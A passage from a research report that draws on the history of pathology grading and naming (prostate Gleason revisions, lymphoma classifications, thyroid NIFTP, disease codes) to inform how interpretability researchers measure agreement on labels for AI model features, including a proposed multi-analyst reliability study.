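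Even the experts who normally read the texts first may have been influenced by automated labels when they compared pairs of features for incoherent splitting, because the screen showed each feature's best-scoring label above its texts. The reference set has a similar weakness, because the author who settled its diagnoses had read Claude Opus 4.8's reasons for its own choices. The two researchers in the study by Liu and colleagues also judged interpretations that the agent had already written.

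### A study with several independent analysts

None of these papers reports chance-corrected agreement among several people who independently wrote labels for the same features. *C²R* comes closest, since its three annotators wrote sentences for the same 30 features. Comparing those sentences would be an easy first step.

A small dedicated study could use six analysts and 60 features, drawn at random from one published dictionary rather than selected for good scores. For each feature, every analyst would read the same activating texts, write a label, and then mark which of 12 new texts fit their own label. Half of the new texts would activate the feature, at strengths from weak to strong, and the other half would be near misses.

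These marks avoid the need to compare free text, because analysts who mean the same thing should mark the same texts however they word their labels. If one analyst means something narrower, their marks will differ on the near misses. The researchers can compute Krippendorff's alpha from the marks to measure reliability, and compare the marks with the real activations to measure validity. An automated explainer and scorer can do the same task, and the researchers can then judge its agreement with people against how well people agree with one another.

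To test anchoring, three of the six analysts would see an automated label before reading the texts and three would not. The groups would change from feature to feature. For ten features, the automated label would belong to a similar feature. Comparing the share of analysts who accept such a label with the share who write something equivalent without seeing it would measure the error that *DECODE* could not detect. The analysts should know in advance that some labels may be wrong.

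Each analyst would also label 20 of the features again several weeks later. A second reading, like the one in the skin study, is needed to separate an analyst's own inconsistency from real differences between analysts.

Sixty features are probably enough. Even if each analyst gave only one yes-or-no answer per feature, the answers from the three who worked without an automated label would be enough to estimate a kappa of 0.6 to within about 0.15. Using twelve texts per feature should narrow that margin further. At four minutes per feature, the whole study would take 32 hours of analysts' time and cost about $2,240 at the $70 an hour that *DECODE* paid its experts.

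## What did revising the prostate cancer grading system change?

Analysts who disagree about whether a feature is "well explained" or "noisy" could try redefining the two labels. Pathologists have redefined the grades in the Gleason system for prostate cancer several times, and decades of patient follow-up show what the revisions improved and how they affected older records.

### Gleason's patterns and the 2005 revision

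The system began in the 1960s in US trials comparing prostate cancer treatments. According to *Current grading of prostate cancer* (Gonzalez Belisario and van Leenders, 2025), the trials' pathologist, Donald Gleason, graded tumors by how their glands grew, because this predicted outcomes better than the look of individual cells. He grouped forms of growth with similar prognoses into five patterns. Pattern 1 had well-formed, densely packed glands, and pattern 5 had almost no glands. Since many tumors contained more than one pattern, he added the numbers of each tumor's two most common patterns to get a score from 2 to 10. A tumor that was mostly pattern 3 with some pattern 4 scored 3 + 4 = 7, and one with only pattern 3 scored 3 + 3 = 6.

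By 2005, pathologists were mostly grading thin needle biopsies, often taken after a blood test for PSA, a protein that the prostate produces. They also had a stain for basal cells, which surround healthy glands but are missing around invasive cancer. This stain would probably have shown that some of the tumors Gleason's generation gave the lowest scores were not cancer.

Low scores on needle biopsies were a particular problem, and in *Prostate Cancer Grading* Epstein repeats his objections to them from 2000. Experts agreed poorly when grading low-grade tumors, and a biopsy score of 2 to 4 could make a dangerous tumor look harmless. Up to half of the tumors with these scores were found to have grown beyond the prostate when surgeons removed it.

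In 2005, the International Society of Urological Pathology (ISUP) met to revise the criteria. It advised pathologists to give a needle biopsy a score below 5 "rarely, if ever", and it moved most cribriform (sieve-like) glands from pattern 3 to pattern 4. *Clinical Validation of the 2005 ISUP Gleason Grading System*, a study that regraded 333 surgically removed prostates, reports that fused glands also moved from pattern 3 to pattern 4, and single cancer cells from pattern 3 to pattern 5.

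The meeting also changed the second number in a biopsy score, which now stands for the highest pattern present, however little of it there is. *The 2019 International Society of Urological Pathology (ISUP) Consensus Conference on Grading* (van Leenders, van der Kwast and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a biopsy with 60% pattern 4, 36% pattern 3 and 4% pattern 5. It now scores 4 + 5 = 9, but Gleason's original rule would have made it 4 + 3 = 7.

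This rule makes doctors less likely to overlook a small amount of aggressive cancer, but it also makes small disagreements more important. Gonzalez Belisario and van Leenders describe a biopsy that is 96% pattern 3, where the remaining 4% could be pattern 4 or pattern 5. If it is pattern 4, the score is 7 and the patient may qualify for active surveillance, which means regular checks instead of immediate treatment. If it is pattern 5, the score is 8 and the patient needs treatment.

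### Why a 6 became a 1

After 2005, the lowest score most patients could get was 6. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *What Kind of Prostate Cancer Do I Have?* (2016), the urologist Patrick Walsh says that "Gleason 6 is as good as it gets", but the piece also describes how a patient who looks up the scale and sees that it runs from 2 to 10 might conclude that a 6 is fairly serious.

Doctors and researchers often pooled the scores into three groups (6, 7 and 8–10). *A contemporary prostate cancer grading system*, by Epstein, Zelefsky and colleagues, lists this practice among the old system's faults. The middle group combined 3 + 4 with 4 + 3, although tumors that are mostly pattern 4 have a worse prognosis. In 2013, a team at Johns Hopkins proposed five groups instead, and ISUP adopted them in 2014 with 90% of the vote.

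| Gleason score | Older pooling | Grade Group |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or less | 6 | 1 |
| 3 + 4 = 7 | 7 | 2 |
| 4 + 3 = 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 8 | 8–10 | 4 |
| 9 or 10 | 8–10 | 5 |

The 2014 meeting also moved the last of the cribriform glands into pattern 4, so the criteria changed along with the numbers.

Strong outcome data support the new groups, which researchers checked against more than 20,000 removed prostates and 16,000 biopsies. *The 2019 Genitourinary Pathology Society (GUPS) White Paper* reports that more than 95% of patients in Grade Group 1 had no biochemical recurrence (a return of PSA in the blood) within five years of surgery, compared with 35% in Grade Group 5. Other studies have linked the groups to metastasis and death. The white paper also cites a study that supports splitting score 7. After five years, 84% of patients whose tumors were 21–50% pattern 4 were free of recurrence, compared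 with 32% of those whose tumors were more than 70% pattern 4.

These results justify the boundaries between the groups, but they don't show that patients understand a Grade Group of 1 better than a Gleason score of 6. The patient summary of *A Contemporary Prostate Cancer Grading System* mentions only a "potential to reduce overtreatment". Many patients probably still hear the Gleason score too. In a survey of 371 clinicians for the GUPS white paper, 65.5% said they used both systems when talking to patients, 27.5% used only the Gleason score and 7% used only Grade Groups.

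### Merging categories can raise or lower kappa

Because the Grade Groups merge some scores and split others, agreement on them isn't directly comparable with agreement on the older scales. A small example shows how much the choice of categories matters. Suppose two pathologists grade the same 100 tumors on a three-grade scale:

| | Second pathologist: 1 | Second pathologist: 2 | Second pathologist: 3 |
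|---|---|---|---|
| **First pathologist: 1** | 30 | 5 | 0 |
| **First pathologist: 2** | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| **First pathologist: 3** | 0 | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 70 tumors. The agreement expected by chance is 0.35² + 0.35² + 0.30² = 0.335, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.335) / (1 − 0.335), or about 0.55.

Merging grades can change kappa without any change in how well either pathologist reads. Merging grades 2 and 3 removes the 20 disagreements between them, which raises observed agreement to 0.90, expected agreement to 0.545, and kappa to 0.78. Merging grades 1 and 2 instead removes only 10 disagreements. Observed agreement rises to 0.80, but expected agreement rises to 0.58, so kappa falls slightly, to 0.52.

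Merging grades never lowers raw agreement, but it raises kappa only if it removes a larger share of the actual disagreements than of the disagreements expected by chance. Merging the upper grades removes 67% of the actual disagreements and 32% of the expected ones, so kappa rises, while merging the lower grades removes 33% of the actual and 37% of the expected, so kappa falls.

Combining score groups also raised kappa in real data. In a 1997 Scottish study by Lessells and colleagues, 12 pathologists graded 46 biopsies. Kappa was 0.41 when the scores were in three groups (2–4, 5–6 and 7–10) and 0.54 when the first two groups were combined.

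Merging grades is reasonable if patients with those grades have similar outcomes and receive the same treatment. Otherwise, it improves measured agreement by discarding a distinction that doctors need. By the same reasoning, splitting score 7 was probably worthwhile even if it gave pathologists another boundary to disagree about.

### Did pathologists agree more after the revisions?

The published figures don't establish what the revision changed. Semsarian, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Low‐risk prostate lesions*, reviewed eight studies of agreement, including those by Lessells, De la Taille, Ström and Bulten. The table adds the study by Korpás and colleagues and one by van der Slot, Hollemans and colleagues (2020), *Inter-observer variability of cribriform architecture and percent Gleason pattern 4*.

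| Study | Readers | Cases | Categories | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lessells, 1997 | 12 pathologists | 46 biopsies | 3 | Kappa 0.41 |
| De la Taille, 2003 | 10 specialists | 104 tissue images | 3 | Kappa 0.28–0.54 |
| Ström, 2020 | 23 specialists | 87 biopsy images | 5 | Kappa 0.60–0.73 |
| Bulten, 2020 | 13 pathologists, 2 trainees | 100 biopsy images | 5, plus benign | Quadratic-weighted kappa 0.82 with experts |
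| Van der Slot and colleagues | 6 pathologists with a special interest | 80 removed prostates | 4 | Ordinal alpha 0.63 |
| Korpás and colleagues | 3 pathologists | 20 biopsies | 5 | Fleiss' kappa 0.29 |

The first two studies predate the 2005 revision, and the other four use Grade Groups. Three of the four later figures are higher than any of the earlier ones, but the studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference to the revisions. Bulten's figure is quadratically weighted, measures readers' agreement with an expert consensus rather than with one another, and comes from a set of cases deliberately chosen to include benign tissue and every grade. Ström's readers were all specialists. The lowest figure in the table also comes from a study that used Grade Groups, but it is based on only 20 cases from a hospital where general pathologists do most of the grading.

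None of these studies had the same pathologists grade the same slides under both the old and the new criteria, which would be a fair test. There is also some reason to expect little improvement in agreement, because the revised pattern 4 includes poorly formed glands, which are hard to tell from pattern 3. In a 2011 study that Semsarian and colleagues include, 11 specialists reached a kappa of 0.76 on 17 images of classic patterns but only 0.27 on 17 images selected as difficult, such as those of pattern 3 glands cut at an angle that makes them look poorly formed.

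Van der Slot and colleagues offer better evidence that the grades are useful despite the disagreement. All six of their pathologists chose the same grade for only 8 of the 80 patients, and the number of patients each placed in Grade Group 1 ranged from 12 to 27. Yet for every pathologist, cancer returned much more often in Grade Groups 4 and 5 combined (46–71%) than in Grade Group 1 (0–14%). The paper says recurrence rose with each step up in grade for every pathologist, but for one of them the first two groups were nearly level, at 14% and 13%. With only 20 recurrences in total, the study can't show whose grades were best.

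### How regrading made survival appear to improve

Changing the criteria also changes what older scores mean. In *Prostate cancer and the Will Rogers phenomenon* (2005), Albertsen and colleagues had one pathologist regrade 1,858 biopsies from 1990–1992 without seeing the original scores. The new readings, made in 2002–2004, raised the average score from 5.95 to 6.8. Of the 454 biopsies originally scored 6, 38% received a higher score and 5% a lower one.

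The researchers then calculated the death rate from prostate cancer twice for the same patients, once with the old scores and once with the new ones, each time adjusting to the same mix of scores. The rate was 2.08 deaths per 100 person-years with the old scores and 1.50 with the new ones, an apparent improvement of 28% even though the patients' outcomes had not changed.

Suppose 10 of 100 men with score 6 die of their cancer, and 30 of 100 men with score 7. Stricter grading would move 40 men from score 6 to score 7, including 6 of the 10 who die. The death rate for score 6 falls from 10% to 6.7%, because the men who moved had a higher risk than those who stayed. The rate for score 7 falls from 30% to 25.7%, because they had a lower risk than the men already there. Under either grading, 40 of the 200 men die. Anyone comparing patients graded in 1990 with patients graded in 2003 could mistake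 these lower death rates for the effect of better treatment.

The new readings were finished before the 2005 meeting, so the formal revision can't have caused the shift. Pathologists' everyday standards had evidently already been changing, and the revision formalized some of that change.

Part of the shift may also have occurred because Albertsen's pathologist was a prostate expert, and experts tend to grade higher than other pathologists using the same system. *Diagnostic significance of reassessment of prostate biopsy specimens by experienced urological pathologists* reports that specialists who reread 1,325 cases from other hospitals raised the Grade Group in 27% and lowered it in 7%. A small study from 2002 avoids this problem because two specialists reread their own cases after about ten years. They raised the grades of 8 of 23 biopsies and lowered 2, which suggests that standards had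 drifted, although the sample is too small to show by how much.

The formal revisions presumably added to the drift. In *Race, tumor location, and disease progression among low‐risk prostate cancer patients*, one pathologist applied the 2014 criteria to older cases and moved 200 patients, or 36%, from score 6 to a higher score. Here, too, the pathologist's own habits may account for part of the change.

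### Two rulebooks for the same slide

In 2019, the grading rules themselves became a source of disagreement when pathologists disputed whether intraductal carcinoma should count toward the grade. In intraductal carcinoma, cancer cells fill existing ducts in the prostate while at least some of the surrounding basal cells survive. It usually occurs next to aggressive invasive cancer.

At an ISUP conference that year, 76% of voters wanted to count intraductal carcinoma toward the score whenever invasive cancer was also present. Van Leenders and colleagues give several reasons. Pathologists often can't distinguish it from invasive cancer without a basal-cell stain, and the older studies linking scores to outcomes had mostly counted both. A written comment outside the score is also easy to ignore. In one series of 62 men with a score of 6 and intraductal carcinoma, 11 went on active surveillance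 even though pathologists had warned in their reports that the intraductal part was high-grade.

In its white paper, the Genitourinary Pathology Society (GUPS) instead recommended reporting intraductal carcinoma separately and leaving it out of the grade. The main argument is that some intraductal growths may be precursors of invasive cancer rather than extensions of it, so counting them could lead to overtreatment. Among 14 men from the same series who had surgery, 3 turned out to have only score 6 cancer. However, pathologists had examined only part of the prostate in all three cases and may have missed more serious cancer.

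The choice between the GUPS and ISUP rules usually makes little difference, because the invasive cancer next to intraductal carcinoma tends to have a high grade anyway. Occasionally, though, it moves a patient from the lowest grade to the highest. *Intermediate risk prostate tumors contain lethal subtypes* describes a patient with a small amount of pattern 3 cancer and extensive intraductal carcinoma, whose cancer was Grade Group 1 under the GUPS rule and Grade Group 5 under the ISUP rule. Two pathologists could have agreed about every gland on his slides and still reported different grades because they followed different rules.

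The societies have now largely resolved the dispute in favor of the ISUP rule. *The Genitourinary Pathology Society and International Society of Urological Pathology Joint Expert Consultation* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2025) reports three rounds of voting by 30 pathologists. Each society's president nominated half of the invited experts. The panel agreed to count intraductal carcinoma toward the grade when it accompanies invasive cancer, unless the two are clearly in different places, such as opposite sides of the prostate. Intraductal carcinoma on its own gets no grade.

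In the most contentious case, where the invasive cancer is only Grade Group 1, 21 of the 30 pathologists voted to count the intraductal part, just above the two-thirds threshold for consensus. New outcome data didn't decide the matter. Shah and colleagues say that recommendations on intraductal carcinoma generally rest on "subjective expert interpretation of inconclusive data". A shared rule still removes one cause of conflicting grades, even if later evidence shows that the other rule would have predicted outcomes better.

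### Converting grades from one version to another

A crosswalk, which maps old categories onto new ones, works well when only the names have changed. For example, the table above converts a score of 4 + 3 to Grade Group 3. But a score recorded only as 7 could belong in Grade Group 2 or 3, and one recorded as 8–10 could belong in 4 or 5. According to the GUPS white paper, about a third of sampled papers from 2016 and 2017 still pooled scores into 6 or less, 7 and 8–10. Researchers can convert those results only if the individual scores were kept.

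The 2025 agreement creates a similar problem. A tumor that was Grade Group 1 with a large intraductal part can now be Grade Group 3, the same grade as a tumor that qualifies on its invasive part alone. Shah and colleagues therefore ask pathologists to keep noting intraductal carcinoma even though it now counts toward the grade. Later researchers can then at least find the affected cases. Recording which version of the rules was used matters for the same reason. Pathologists often don't state in their reports which of the 2019 rules they followed, although *Cribriform versus Intraductal* advises doing so in both reports and research papers.

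A crosswalk can't correct for changed criteria, because a 3 + 3 from 1991 and a 3 + 3 from today can describe different tumors. Researchers instead need current readers to regrade a sample of old slides without seeing the original grades. Larger samples give more precise estimates. Albertsen's figure of 38%, from 454 biopsies, has a margin of error of about 4 or 5 percentage points, while the 8 upgrades among 23 biopsies have a margin of about 20. Even a large sample corrects only group statistics, because it can show that roughly four in ten old 6s would now score higher, but not which ones.

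Feature labels will need both crosswalks and retesting. Renaming "plural nouns" to "plurals" requires only a crosswalk from the old label to the new one. Deciding that "police" now counts as a plural noun changes the criterion, so someone has to retest a sample of the old features on saved texts. Changing a criterion can also make averages misleading, as it did for cancer survival. If a team tightens its definition of "well explained" and moves the weakest of those features into "noisy", the average detection score could rise in both groups without any label improving.

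## How did pathologists settle on common names, and why do they still split?

The prostate societies disagreed about how to apply a shared set of grades. In the 1970s, pathologists who studied lymphoma, a cancer of white blood cells called lymphocytes, didn't even have a common list of diseases. They didn't agree on one until 2001, and in 2022 it split into two lists.

### A translation that became a classification

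Harris's *Diagnosis of NHL* lists six lymphoma classifications from the 1970s, which were based on different principles. Rappaport's system, common in the United States, classified tumors by their growth pattern and the look of their cells, while the Kiel system, common in Europe, classified them by the type of normal cell they resembled. The same tumor could be called "nodular, poorly differentiated lymphocytic" in Rappaport's system and "centroblastic-centrocytic" in the Kiel system. Some names were also wrong. Most tumors that Rappaport called "histiocytic" turned out to consist of lymphocytes, not histiocytes (another kind of immune cell).

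Pathologists could use different names and still make the same judgment. In *Burkitt-type lymphoma in France among non-Hodgkin malignant lymphomas in Caucasian children*, two pathologists reviewed 87 cases, one using Kiel terms and the other a modified version of Rappaport's. After seeing the clinical data and each other's opinions, they disagreed on only four cases. The first pathologist called all four Burkitt-type lymphoma, and the second gave them other diagnoses.

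The US National Cancer Institute paid for a large comparison of systems for classifying non-Hodgkin's lymphomas, which are all lymphomas except Hodgkin's disease. In *National Cancer Institute sponsored study of classifications of non-Hodgkin's lymphomas* (1982), twelve pathologists tested the six leading systems on 1,175 cases from three American institutions and one Italian one. Six of the pathologists each championed one of the systems, and the other six had no such allegiance. All six systems did about equally well in reproducibility and in how they related to patients' outcomes, so the results gave nobody a reason to switch.

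The group instead published the Working Formulation, which listed ten main types, defined each only by its appearance under the microscope, and gave the equivalent terms in all six systems. They offered it as "a means of translation" and said it was not a new classification. Fisher and Oken's *Non-Hodgkin's Lymphomas* has a typical table from the years that followed, with the Working Formulation's names in one column and Rappaport's in the other.

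It became a classification anyway. According to *Lymphoma 2006* (2006), the major journals required authors to use it, and it came to dominate published research, although European pathologists largely kept the Kiel system. Doctors also relied on its grouping of the ten types into low, intermediate and high grade. *Management of Intermediate-Grade Lymphomas* objects that the intermediate group combined unlike diseases. One member, follicular large-cell lymphoma, was not curable, although its grade implied that it was. Another, diffuse small-cleaved-cell lymphoma, was itself a mixture.

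The translation doesn't seem to have made diagnoses much more reproducible. In *A new working formulation of non-Hodgkin's lymphomas* (1983), researchers reclassified 230 cases and reported reproducibility of 81% for Rappaport's system, 79% for Kiel and 85% for the Working Formulation. *Lymphoma 2006* gives a much lower figure for the mid-1980s, with a chance of not much more than 50% that a second pathologist would reach the same subtype.

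### Defining a disease by several kinds of evidence

In 1991, pathologists from Europe and the United States began meeting as the International Lymphoma Study Group. According to VJHemOnc's *The REAL classification of lymphoma* (2019), one of their first results was finding that "intermediate lymphocytic lymphoma" and "centrocytic lymphoma" were two traditions' names for the same disease. They renamed it mantle cell lymphoma.

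In 1994, nineteen members of the group published the Revised European-American Classification of Lymphoid Neoplasms (REAL), which listed the diseases they could recognize with the methods of the time. They defined each disease by four kinds of evidence: how the cells look, which proteins they carry (the immunophenotype), their genetic changes, and how the illness behaves in patients. Laboratories find the immunophenotype by applying antibodies that each bind to one protein. This can show, for example, whether a tumor arose from B cells or T cells, the two main kinds of lymphocyte.

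No single kind of evidence had priority, and the weight given to each kind could differ by disease. Harris and colleagues (2000), in *Lymphoma classification*, blame much of the earlier controversy on the assumption that classification needed one guiding principle. Once they dropped that assumption, people from rival schools could agree on a disease without first agreeing on a theory of lymphoma. A definition of a feature inside an AI model could similarly require evidence about both the inputs that activate it and its effects.

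REAL's critics included the oncologist Saul Rosenberg, who wrote that average, well-trained pathologists had to be able to reproduce a classification with easily available techniques. Others complained that treating doctors had had no say, or that nobody had shown that the immunophenotype mattered to patients. Melnyk, Rodriguez and colleagues (1997) addressed the last objection in *Evaluation of the revised European-American lymphoma classification confirms the clinical relevance*. They studied 560 aggressive lymphomas and concluded that the immunophenotype did matter.

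### The 1997 test

The Non-Hodgkin's Lymphoma Classification Project tested REAL on a larger scale and reported the results in *A clinical evaluation of the International Lymphoma Study Group Classification* (1997). It collected 1,403 consecutive cases from nine sites around the world, all from previously untreated patients seen between 1988 and 1990. Using consecutive cases avoided the excess of difficult cases that complicates the breast and skin studies. Five expert hematopathologists (specialists in diseases of the blood and lymph nodes), none of whom had written REAL, traveled to the sites. Each classified every case and reread a random 20%. The panel also reached a consensus diagnosis for every case.

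They confirmed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma in 98.2% of the cases. About a fifth of the cases belonged to disease types that REAL had newly recognized. The experts made their diagnoses both before and after seeing the immunophenotype, and *Lymphoma 2006* gives the results for several diseases:

| Diagnosis | Before immune markers | After immune markers |
|---|---|---|
| Follicular lymphoma | 93% | 94% |
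| Diffuse large B-cell lymphoma | 73% | 87% |
| Anaplastic large-cell and other peripheral T-cell lymphomas | 41–46% | 85–86% |
| Grade of a follicular lymphoma | 60–72% | No improvement |

The markers helped most with the lymphomas that were hardest to identify by appearance. They removed about half of the errors for diffuse large B-cell lymphoma and roughly three-quarters for the T-cell lymphomas. Follicular lymphoma has a distinctive growth pattern, so the markers barely improved its diagnosis. They also did not help with grading it, which depends on how many large cells the pathologist sees.

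The same experts read the same cases with and without the markers, so the markers very probably caused the gain. The accuracy figures themselves are probably too high, as the breast panel's were, because accuracy presumably meant agreeing with a consensus that each expert had helped to decide.

The study also doesn't show that REAL was easier to reproduce than its predecessors. REAL's overall reproducibility was 85%, the same figure the 1983 study reported for the Working Formulation, although the two studies used different cases and may have measured reproducibility differently.

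Rosenberg's objection was about average pathologists, so results from five traveling experts couldn't answer it. A smaller study, *Comparison of lymphoid neoplasm classification*, comes closer. A community center and an academic center independently classified 188 cases with REAL's criteria and chose the same subtype for 167 (88.8%).

### How REAL became the WHO's list

According to *Classification of Myelodysplastic, Myeloproliferative, and Myelodysplastic/Myeloproliferative Neoplasms* (Arber and Orazi, 2025), the World Health Organization (WHO) then adopted REAL's approach. The editors of its tumor series approached Elaine Jaffe, who had co-written REAL and was president of the Society for Hematopathology. She and the society agreed to help if the European Association for Haematopathology also took part and if a clinical advisory committee that included treating doctors met before publication.

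The committee met in 1997, and the WHO published the classification in 2001. The Working Formulation had sorted lymphomas into broad clinical groups, but the doctors decided against this because treatment depended on the specific disease. The new classification gained wide acceptance, and the same partnership produced the next edition in 2008 and its revision in 2017.

Before the 2008 edition, according to Harris, the clinical advisers wanted to simplify or abolish the grades of follicular lymphoma. The pathologists accepted that the grades were poorly reproducible, but kept them because no other finding under the microscope predicted outcomes. They also considered renumbering the grades, but decided that giving old numbers new definitions would confuse people.

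### The split of 2022

In 2020 IARC, the WHO cancer agency that publishes the tumor series, told the two societies that it would not use their advisory committee for the fifth edition. In *The WHO Classification of Haematolymphoid Tumours*, Cree (2022), IARC's head of classification, describes the committee as self-appointed, with a membership that had changed little over many years and an obscure process for choosing new members. IARC replaced it with an editorial board. Pathology societies nominate the board's standing members, who can serve for at most six years, and IARC selects authors largely by their recent publications. About 420 people contributed to the new edition.

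The societies thought that abandoning the committee removed the broad review that had made earlier editions acceptable. They held their own meeting in Chicago in September 2021 and published the International Consensus Classification (ICC) in 2022, the same year IARC released overviews of the fifth edition. Arber and Orazi point out that both groups drew on the same literature. The split began as a dispute about who should decide and had little to do with new evidence.

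Falini, Martino and Lazzi (2022), in *A comparison of the International Consensus and 5th World Health Organization classifications*, set the two lists of B-cell lymphomas side by side. Most entries match, but some differ:

| Disease | WHO fifth edition | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| Nodular lymphocyte predominant lymphoma | A Hodgkin lymphoma | A B-cell lymphoma |
| Marginal zone tumor of the skin | "Lymphoma" | "Lymphoproliferative disorder" |
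| B-cell prolymphocytic leukemia | Deleted, with its cases placed under other diseases | Kept, with stricter exclusions |
| High-grade lymphoma with *MYC* and *BCL6* rearrangements | No separate entry | Provisional entry |

A crosswalk is enough for the first two rows, where mainly the names differ, but not for the last two, where the categories have different boundaries. The WHO also made follicular grading optional for most cases, while the ICC kept it.

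Figures for how often the choice of system changes a diagnosis come mainly from bone marrow diseases. In myelodysplastic syndromes (MDS), the marrow produces defective blood cells, and some patients develop acute myeloid leukemia (AML). Doctors judge how close a patient is to leukemia partly from the percentage of immature cells, called blasts. The ICC created an intermediate category, MDS/AML, for adults with 10–19% blasts, whom the WHO still classifies as having MDS.

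*Comparison of the 2022 world health organization classification and international consensus classification* reports that this change moved 25.5% of 635 MDS patients into the new category. *AML classification in the year 2023* reports that the category affected 9% of its patients, but its cohort evidently also included people with acute leukemia. The choice of classification can affect treatment. The ICC's category may let a patient join trials for either MDS or AML, while the WHO feared it would lead to overtreatment.

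*Acute myeloid leukemia and myelodysplastic neoplasms* compared the WHO's fifth edition and the ICC with the WHO's 2016 version in 77 leukemia patients. The fifth edition moved 29.9% of them to a different group and the ICC moved 41.6%, while for another 33 patients only the name of the group changed. *WHO/ICC Classification for Myelodysplastic Neoplasms/Syndromes Performs Better for Subtype Cytomorphological Diagnosis?* points out that several of the differences between the systems depend on the blast percentage, which readers judge subjectively. If one reader counts 9% and another 10%, the patient's disease category changes under the ICC, but only the subtype of MDS changes under the WHO system.

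There has been some reconciliation between the two systems, but they have not merged. Falini and colleagues suggested that pathologists report both diagnoses for the time being. In 2024, Macintyre, Döhner and colleagues published guides to the differences in *Precision hematology* on behalf of the European Hematology Association, and hoped for "fruitful reconvergence". The final version of the WHO's edition went online that March, and the European Association for Haematopathology announced it to members in *Book Published*, although it had backed the ICC. In September 2025, Matos and Rego's *The tower of babel in hematology* still described two systems.

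Reporting both names is practical as long as the report also gives the findings behind them. A reader who knows the blast percentage and the mutations can usually work out either diagnosis, and may be able to apply a future classification system too.

### Taking the word "cancer" out of a name

The ICC calls the skin tumor a "lymphoproliferative disorder" partly because the tumor is so rarely dangerous. Thyroid pathologists had made a similar change in 2016. They had long diagnosed the encapsulated follicular variant of papillary thyroid carcinoma mostly by the look of its cell nuclei. Many patients had their whole thyroid removed and then received radioactive iodine, even when the tumor had not grown into or through its capsule.

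For *Nomenclature Revision for Encapsulated Follicular Variant of Papillary Thyroid Carcinoma* (2016), Nikiforov and colleagues assembled 24 thyroid pathologists to agree on criteria and compare outcomes. All 109 patients with noninvasive tumors were alive without disease after a median of 13 years, although 67 had only part of the thyroid removed and none received radioactive iodine. Among 101 patients with invasive tumors, 12 had a recurrence or other adverse event, and two died of the disease. The group renamed the noninvasive tumor "noninvasive follicular thyroid neoplasm with papillary-like nuclear features", or NIFTP.

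This is good evidence, but zero events among 109 patients is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%. Also, every patient in the noninvasive group had at least ten years of follow-up, so the group could not include anyone who had died sooner.

The first criteria for NIFTP allowed papillae, the finger-like growths typical of ordinary papillary cancer, in up to 1% of the tumor. Other researchers then found tumors that met the criteria but carried a mutation typical of papillary cancer or had spread to lymph nodes. In 2018 the group tightened the criteria to exclude tumors with any well-formed papillae and recommended, but did not require, a test for the mutation. Tumors diagnosed as NIFTP in 2016 and in 2019 therefore didn't all meet the same standard, even though the name stayed the same.

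Renaming also changed which disagreements matter. Previously, when two pathologists disagreed about the nuclei, one might diagnose a benign tumor and the other a cancer. Now the disagreement is usually between a benign tumor and NIFTP, neither of which normally needs further treatment. Pathologists may disagree as often as before, but with less harm to the patient. Missing a small invasion of the capsule has become more serious, because this finding now separates NIFTP from cancer.

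Some doctors have proposed removing "cancer" from the name of the lowest prostate Grade Group as well. Semsarian and colleagues cite evidence from other low-risk tumors that patients may be more willing to accept monitoring when the name leaves out the word. Outcomes under monitoring are also good. In a Johns Hopkins cohort of 1,818 men, 0.1% had died of prostate cancer or developed metastases after 15 years.

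But 32% of that cohort had moved to a higher grade by then. Pathologists diagnose NIFTP after a surgeon has removed the tumor, so they can examine its whole capsule. The prostate grade usually comes from needle samples, which may have missed something worse. The case for the new thyroid name therefore doesn't apply directly to the prostate.

### Codes that outlast names

Medical databases store codes next to tumor names so that renaming a tumor doesn't break the link to older cases. The WHO's books give each tumor a code from the International Classification of Diseases for Oncology (ICD-O), as IARC's *WHO Classification of Tumours of Haematopoietic and Lymphoid Tissues* does for blood cancers. Four digits identify the tumor type, and a digit after a slash describes its behavior, where 0 is benign, 1 uncertain, 2 confined to its original site and 3 malignant. The follicular variant of papillary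 thyroid carcinoma is 8340/3, and NIFTP is 8349/1.

A registry that counts only malignant tumors will record fewer thyroid cancers after the switch to the new code, and anyone who looks at the codes can see why. But the old code, 8340/3, doesn't record whether the tumor was invasive, so someone has to go back to the reports or slides to find earlier patients who had what pathologists now call NIFTP.

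SNOMED CT, a vocabulary for electronic health records, separates names from meanings more thoroughly. Each concept has a permanent code that carries no meaning of its own, and each can have any number of names. The code stays the same if only the preferred name changes. If a concept proves ambiguous or wrong, the maintainers mark it inactive and link it to one or more possible replacements, but they don't delete it or reuse its code. An old record therefore still points to the concept its author chose.

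Codes also let researchers use old data at the level of detail it supports. In one scheme for pooling lymphoma studies, records with the code 9684 count as diffuse large B-cell lymphoma at one level of a hierarchy, but researchers should leave them out of analyses at the next, more detailed level. Researchers studying features could similarly keep an old "plural nouns" label in a count of grammatical features but exclude it from a comparison of plurals in different subjects.

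Converting old diagnoses from their written reports is less reliable. When researchers assigned about 300 lymphomas to WHO categories from the reports alone, their assignments matched a fresh review of the slides 78% of the time overall, 92% when they were confident and 69% when they were not. Recording their confidence therefore helped identify which cases to check.

### What agreement on names leaves open

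A committee can decide that two names refer to one disease, as one did for mantle cell lymphoma, and set the criteria everyone should use, but it can't make the category correspond to a single disease. Experts using immune markers identified diffuse large B-cell lymphoma 87% of the time, yet studies of gene activity later divided it into at least two diseases that look alike under the microscope. According to *Lymphoma 2006*, patients with one survived twice as long as patients with the other on the same treatment. Better training or another vote would not have revealed the difference, because the pathologists already agreed on the diagnosis.

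Interpretability researchers could likewise settle at one meeting whether "plural nouns" covers "police" without learning whether the features with that label belong together.

Pathologists can also apply the same criteria differently. Between 2010 and 2013, well after the WHO's list had become standard, French experts reviewed almost 37,000 newly diagnosed lymphomas. They changed the diagnosis in 19.7% of cases, most often because the first pathologist had chosen the wrong subtype. They changed 37.8% of the provisional diagnoses sent for a second opinion, but only 3.7% of the firm ones. The first pathologists mostly knew which of their diagnoses might be wrong, so expert review was most useful for those.

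## Which measures raised agreement among pathologists?

A common list of diseases wasn't enough to make diagnoses agree, so researchers have tried at least four other measures: dropping criteria that pathologists can't reproduce, training pathologists on shared examples, adding a stain, and using a computer.

### Keeping only the criteria that readers can reproduce

In IgA nephropathy, an antibody called IgA collects in the glomeruli, the kidney's filtering units. A stain for the antibody makes the disease easy to diagnose, but the damage ranges from almost none to severe, and pathologists had no common way to grade it. In a 2006 survey, only 37% of kidney pathologists used any classification for the disease, and among them they used five different ones.

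An international group then built a new classification, which Roberts, Cook and colleagues, in *The Oxford classification of IgA nephropathy*, describe step by step:

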